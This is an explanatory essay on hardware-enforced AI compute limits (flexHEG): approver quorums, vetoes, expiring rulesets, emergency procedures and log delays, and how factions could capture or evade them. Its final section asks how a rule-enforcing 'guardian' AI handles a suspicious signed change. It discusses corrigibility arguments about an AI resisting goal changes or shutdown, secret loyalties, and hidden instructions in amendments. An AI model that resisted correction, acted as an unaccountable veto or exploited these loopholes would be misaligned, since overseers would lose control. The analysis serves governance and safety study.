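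Enforcing a limit of 10^26 operations requires adding up counts from thousands of chips, because each chip performs only a small part of a large run. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each chip send, along with its data, a list of how many operations every contributing chip has performed. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips exchanged only totals, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list shows that A performed 2,000 of B's 3,000, so the true total is 3,000.

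The guarantee processor installs a new ruleset only if enough of the parties to the agreement have signed it. The number of signatures required can depend on the change. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a number within a set range might need a smaller majority. For the data-centre rule, three of five approvers might be able to set the limit anywhere between 10^25 and 10^26, while a higher limit would need four. Both ends of the range have to be fixed numbers. If the range were "up to ten times the current limit", three approvers could raise the limit from 10^26 to 10^27 and then to 10^28.

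### Vetoes and votes

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also by Aarne and Petrie, proposes, as a simple starting point, that every approver sign each change. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states might share one seat. Since each approver has a veto, the others cannot turn the rules against it. But a new restriction has to wait until the approver least worried about the risk agrees to it. Adding approvers slows negotiations and makes it more likely that one of them is very relaxed about risk.

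The alternative is a vote, in which a change needs k of n votes. States could hold different numbers of votes, and even a large company might bargain for some. To block a change alone, a state needs at least n − k + 1 votes. If a change needs six of nine votes, for example, a state with three votes can't block it, because the other six are enough to adopt it, but a state with four can. Aarne and Petrie give the minimum as n − k, which is one too few.

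If a state has fewer votes than that, the others could adopt a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. They also see a case for voting, because a large majority could then restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. States might accept this if they were unsure which of them would become too powerful.

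A company could reduce the harm that vetoes do by letting its outside approvers veto only changes that loosen the rules. The approvers would then be unable to stop anyone from tightening a rule, such as by lowering a limit.

### Rules that expire

A signed update has no effect until operators install it, and an operator who prefers the old limit may choose not to. FlexHEG rulesets would therefore expire. A clock inside the device would track the lifetime of each version, perhaps one month for the earliest versions and three months for later ones. When a version expired, the chip would lock until the operator installed a newer one. Petrie and colleagues call this expiry the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because the owner could block a shutdown message.

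The lifetime determines how long an operator can ignore a new rule. Suppose version 8 lowers the limit from 10^27 to 10^26 operations, but an operator keeps version 7 until it expires. If version 7 has three months left, a 58-day run of 5 × 10^26 operations can finish under the old limit. If it has one week left, the data centre can perform only about 6 × 10^25 operations before it has to load version 8. Short lifetimes mean more work for operators, especially if they keep their machines off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a data diode, a connection that can physically carry data in only one direction, so renewals can get in but no data can leak out.

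Expiry also gives anyone who must approve the next version a way to demand concessions from the other approvers as the deadline approaches. The danger is greater if that approver has secretly found a way around the enclosure, since refusing to sign would then disable only the others' chips. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of approvers, or perhaps even one, keep the current version in force while negotiations continue.

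If one approver can grant an extension alone, it can cheat. Suppose all three approvers sign version 8, but one secretly signs an extension of version 7 for its own data centre. The chips there receive a valid extension and cannot detect that version 8 exists. Requiring two of the three signatures would stop an approver from doing this alone, but two approvers could then refuse an extension to force concessions from the third. Attestation would show which version each chip had loaded, but an approver could smuggle some of its chips to a secret site and claim they were lost in transit.

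Aarne and Petrie also suggest making double signing impossible. Each approver's key would sit in its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign conflicting documents. They leave the details to further research. The method would fail if an approver kept a copy of the key elsewhere. A guardian AI could reduce this risk by accepting an extension only with proof that it was in a witnessed public log, where the other approvers could see it.

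Whether the parties would keep to such an agreement depends partly on how much they could gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning an unrestricted AI race is worth 1.5. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the first bloc to break the agreement would win with probability P, breaking it is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × P, which exceeds 1 only if P is above about 74%. These figures are assumptions, and the threshold is sensitive to them, falling to about 56% if winning is worth 2.

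Rules enforced by the chips could raise P, because a bloc that had secretly escaped the rules would be racing against rivals still bound by them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement in which the blocs only verify each other's conduct would probably be more stable. A company has a similar problem if a director has a secret exemption from the limit, since the exemption is most useful when nobody else can change the limit.

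### Limits on future rules

States or companies without a veto may accept a guarantee about what future rules can contain. One option is a baseline ruleset that a chip returns to, instead of locking, when its current rules expire. The baseline might allow any computation on a small cluster of chips with a slow connection to the outside, as well as specific models the authorities have approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline would also make voting more acceptable, because an outvoted state could refuse an update and still use its chips for ordinary purposes.

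But Petrie and colleagues point out that nobody could reliably fix a bug in the baseline, because owners could refuse the repair. They also warn that an approved model might turn out to be dangerous long after its release.

A guardian could have a permanent limit, such as "No later version may raise the limit above 10^27." A faction that controlled all five approvers could not change this sentence, but it could redefine the unit of computing so that the same number allowed much larger runs. Aarne and Petrie see the same difficulty in their field, where they doubt that anyone could write a precise ban on rules that favour particular states.

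A ratchet lets rules change in only one direction, which in Aarne and Petrie's version is toward being more permissive. This needs no special mechanism, because owners who are free to ignore updates will install only those that benefit them. The ratchet protects owners from abusive new rules, but it also prevents regulators from lowering a limit or closing a loophole. It might suit the aftermath of a major AI accident, when governments could ban all large workloads and then permit one type at a time.

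A ratchet that allows only stricter rules would prevent any faction from raising the limit, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting an error that made the rule too strict, such as the formatting mistake that turns 10^26 into 1026. Either ratchet is safe only if the first version has no serious errors that the ratchet would make permanent.

Time limits make these commitments less risky. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which owners tie their chips to a ruleset for a fixed period and cannot release them early. Rivals could make matching commitments and promise to renew them well before they expire, so that a failure to renew would be a warning. A company could similarly bind its guardian to a limit no higher than 10^26 for one year. If the limit proved too strict, the company would be stuck with it for at most a year.

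The procedure for changing rules can itself be changed, and that process needs protection too. In the talk *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), who developed the original flexHEG concept, calls for "a quorum to change the quorum", so that one government or a few could start the system and admit others later without making new hardware. He also wants updates to be able to permanently rule out some future policies, and he opposes any secret mechanism for shutting down an owner's chips.

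If changing the quorum is easier than changing the rules, an attacker will start with the quorum. Suppose raising the limit takes four of five approvers, but three of five can replace an approver. Three insiders could replace the other two with allies and then raise the limit with all five votes. The real quorum is therefore the smallest group that can change the rules through any series of permitted steps.

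### What exists of flexHEG

FlexHEG is still a proposal. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) predicted that a concerted effort could produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still described counting operations on the chip as the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal. Davidad divided the design into six smaller problems and acknowledged that not all of them were completely solved.

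The prototypes cover only parts of the design or related ideas. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures power use from outside the chip. Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* describes a proof of concept, developed with Mithril Security, for leasing a valuable AI model to an untrusted party while keeping the model confidential. AMD has announced chips with a second layer of silicon that detects physical attacks and can stop the chip from starting. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that samples are not due until the second half of 2027 and that AMD does not claim the chips are tamper-proof.

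A finished design would also take time to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would displace older ones in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chip maker started work on them. But a data centre could now use ordinary software to apply many of the update rules to a guardian, such as expiry dates and different quorums for different changes. Without a special chip, the machine's owner could bypass these rules more easily.

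### Emergencies

Davidad wants flexHEG policies to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe. It is easy to send a signed file that often, but hard for several people to read and understand a new rule in ten minutes. Arbitrum's security council takes at least a day on average. An emergency procedure therefore has to drop some of the usual checks, which makes it the natural target for an attacker.

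Suppose ordinary changes to a guardian's rules need three of five approvers and emergency changes need two. If each approver independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls enough of them is 0.12% for an ordinary change and about 2.3% for an emergency change, nearly twenty times as high. An attacker could use the emergency process by convincingly faking an emergency.

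In April 2022 an attacker used an emergency procedure to rob Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project whose users voted on changes. The procedure let a two-thirds majority adopt a proposal after one day. The attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's funds, waited a day, and then borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency. The loan gave the attacker enough votes to adopt the proposal, and the attacker repaid it in the same transaction. The project lost about $182 million. The waiting period did not help because nobody stopped the proposal in time.

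Narrowing the emergency approvers' powers would limit the damage most. If they can only tighten rules, and cannot replace an approver or alter the emergency procedure, an attacker who controls them cannot allow a dangerous run. The full quorum could also approve several emergency rules in advance, such as a limit of 10^25 and a complete pause. Two approvers would then only have to choose between rules that others had already reviewed, so they could realistically respond within ten minutes.

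Emergency rules should also expire automatically, but this works only if the people who declared the emergency cannot renew it alone. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades. A guardian's emergency limit could end after 14 days unless the full quorum extended it, and two approvers should not be able to declare the same emergency again on the fifteenth day.

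A later review can discourage false emergencies. Within a month, reviewers who did not sign the emergency rule could publish what the signers knew, who gained from the rule, and whether the ordinary procedure would have been fast enough. An approver who invented an emergency to delay a rival's training run could lose their seat. But the reviewers should not punish honest mistakes, because approvers who expect punishment for every false alarm will hesitate in a real emergency.

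Sometimes the urgent change is to loosen a rule. If a limit of 10^26 had turned into 1026, for example, two approvers could have the power to restore the previous text under a new version number, so that the guardian did not reject it as a rollback. However, if the organization had just lowered the limit from 10^27 to 10^26, an attacker could use this power to bring back 10^27. The organization can prevent that by forbidding emergency approvers to restore any limit above 10^26.

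### How long a looser rule should wait

The time a looser rule should wait in the public log depends on how quickly the outside monitor works. Suppose the monitor reads the log once a week and needs three days to check a change. If a change appears just after a reading, any objection will come ten days later. The table assumes changes are equally likely to appear at any time of the week.

| Delay | Chance that the monitor can object in time | Delay compared with a 58-day training run |
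|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | 2% |
| 7 days | 57% | 12% |
| 14 days | 100% | 24% |
| 30 days | 100% | 52% |

A seven-day delay is enough only if the monitor reads the log more often. If the monitor read it daily, an objection would take at most four days. A 30-day delay gives this monitor no advantage over a 14-day delay, though the extra time might help if the monitor fell ill or wanted a second opinion.

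Stricter rules should take effect at once. If the approvers announced that the limit would fall from 10^27 to 10^26 in 30 days, developers could rush to start larger runs before the deadline, and the new limit wouldn't cover those runs because the example rule applies only when a run starts. If it is unclear from comparing the two versions whether a change is stricter, the organization should treat it as looser.

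The delay needs protection from the same attackers. If the approvers could shorten it with immediate effect, a faction could set it to zero and raise the limit a minute later. Any change that shortens the delay should therefore take effect only after the existing delay has passed.

Petrie and Aarne propose a delay for a different purpose. A developer might get around a limit on the size of a training run by stopping at 10^26 operations and continuing from the saved model as if it were a new run. To slow this down, chips could refuse outside data until it was about three months old, unless an auditor had vouched for it. Reaching 10^27 operations in steps of 10^26 would then take more than two years. This delay closes a loophole in the limit but doesn't stop anyone from changing the limit itself.

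### The limit of 10^26 on both paths

An organization could combine these safeguards as follows:

| | Raising the limit to 10^27 | Lowering it to 10^25 in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Three of five approvers | Two of five, choosing a rule approved in advance |
| Publication | In the public log before the delay begins | In the public log immediately |
| Start | After 14 days, unless the monitor objects | Within ten minutes |
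| End | When a later version replaces it | After 14 days, unless three of five extend it |
| Review | By the monitor before it takes effect | By people who did not sign it, within a month |

Suppose three approvers sign the higher limit on 1 June. If the monitor does not object, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations can start on 15 June and finish around 12 August. If the monitor objects on 9 June, the limit stays at 10^26 and the run has to wait unless it passes an evaluation. The delay is expensive for an honest developer, but the monitor does not have to track down a model that has already been trained.

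Suppose that on 1 June the limit is 10^26 operations and researchers find a dangerous ability in a model trained with 5 × 10^25. Two approvers choose the emergency limit of 10^25, and the guardian starts enforcing it within ten minutes. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations that started the day before still has more than nine days left. The example rule would let it continue, so the emergency version should also pause any current run that will exceed the new limit. On 15 June the limit returns to 10^26 unless three approvers have decided otherwise.

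An attacker who controls two approvers can use the emergency path to stop large training runs for two weeks. An attacker who controls three can use the ordinary path to raise the limit, but the change will be public for 14 days before it takes effect.

### A properly signed but suspicious change

A guardian might also notice that something is wrong with a rule change. Suppose version 9 of the rules arrives at 3 a.m. with three valid signatures and a note describing it as a typo correction. It raises the limit to 10^27 operations. An hour earlier, a developer asked to start an unevaluated run of 5 × 10^26 operations. The guardian could obey the new rule, pause it and report it to somebody, or refuse it.

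The main argument for obeying comes from research on corrigibility, which means that an AI system cooperates when the people responsible for it try to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) argues that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because it would do less to achieve the old one afterwards. For example, a guardian might score one point for each unevaluated run above 10^26 that it blocks, and expect to block 20 next year. If the limit were raised to 10^27, it would block only five. It would score 15 fewer points under its current scoring, so it has a reason to find fault with the change even if the change is sensible.

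Designers cannot easily fix this by adjusting the score. Soares and colleagues consider an AI with a shutdown button. If the AI scores more by continuing to work, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it scores more by shutting down, it has a reason to get somebody to press it. If both outcomes score the same, it has no reason to interfere, but also no reason to keep the button working. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. A policy engine such as Open Policy Agent has no goals to defend, so this argument applies only to guardians that can plan.

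Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude says Claude should place a very high priority on not undermining legitimate human oversight. When people disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say by default, though Claude may object openly or decline to take part. Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that its chain of authority is compromised, such as stolen weights or unauthorized training by an employee, or if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, escape, or resist shutdown or retraining.

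Anthropic wrote this mainly for an assistant, which does little harm by being passive. A passive guardian could let every run through, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do when it stops trusting its instructions. It could apply the stricter of the two limits while still letting the operators switch it off. The chips would then have to refuse large runs until a working guardian approved them. Otherwise, the operators could easily get around the limit by switching the guardian off.

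There are good reasons not to let a guardian judge amendments to its own rules. If it has misunderstood a rule, that misunderstanding may make the correction look suspicious to it. If somebody has given it a secret loyalty, it could block every change that would hurt whoever it secretly serves. A hidden instruction in the amendment's explanation could also cause it to accept a bad change or reject a good one. In effect, the guardian would become a sixth approver whose veto the other five could not overrule.

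A purely obedient guardian will enforce rule changes made by whoever controls the approval process, including a chief executive who has replaced two of the five approvers. A human guard might have questioned such a change, so the guardian's designers need some substitute for that check.

Pausing a suspicious change and reporting it is a reasonable substitute for refusing it, because a false alarm then does little harm. Suppose one signed change in 200 is corrupt, and the guardian flags 90% of corrupt changes and 5% of honest ones. In 200 changes, it would flag on average 0.9 corrupt ones and about 10 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. If it refused every change it flagged, it would block about 11 honest changes for each corrupt one. If it instead paused them for a week and alerted the outside monitor, the honest changes would take effect a week late.

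The power to pause a change can also be narrow. A simple program could apply fixed tests, such as whether the change loosens a limit, whether a "typing correction" alters a number, and whether a pending request would benefit. Version 9 would fail all of them. The guardian would keep the old limit for seven days and then obey the new one, unless an independent panel upheld the monitor's objection. It could not pause the same change twice or delay a stricter rule. It would refuse a change outright only for reasons the approvers had fixed in advance, such as a missing signature or a limit above a permanent maximum. An attacker who knew the tests could try to write a change that passed them, and a captured panel could dismiss every objection.

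If every looser rule has to wait 14 days before it takes effect, the guardian doesn't need the power to pause one. It can tell the monitor at once that version 9 looks suspicious, and people then have two weeks to decide whether to allow it.
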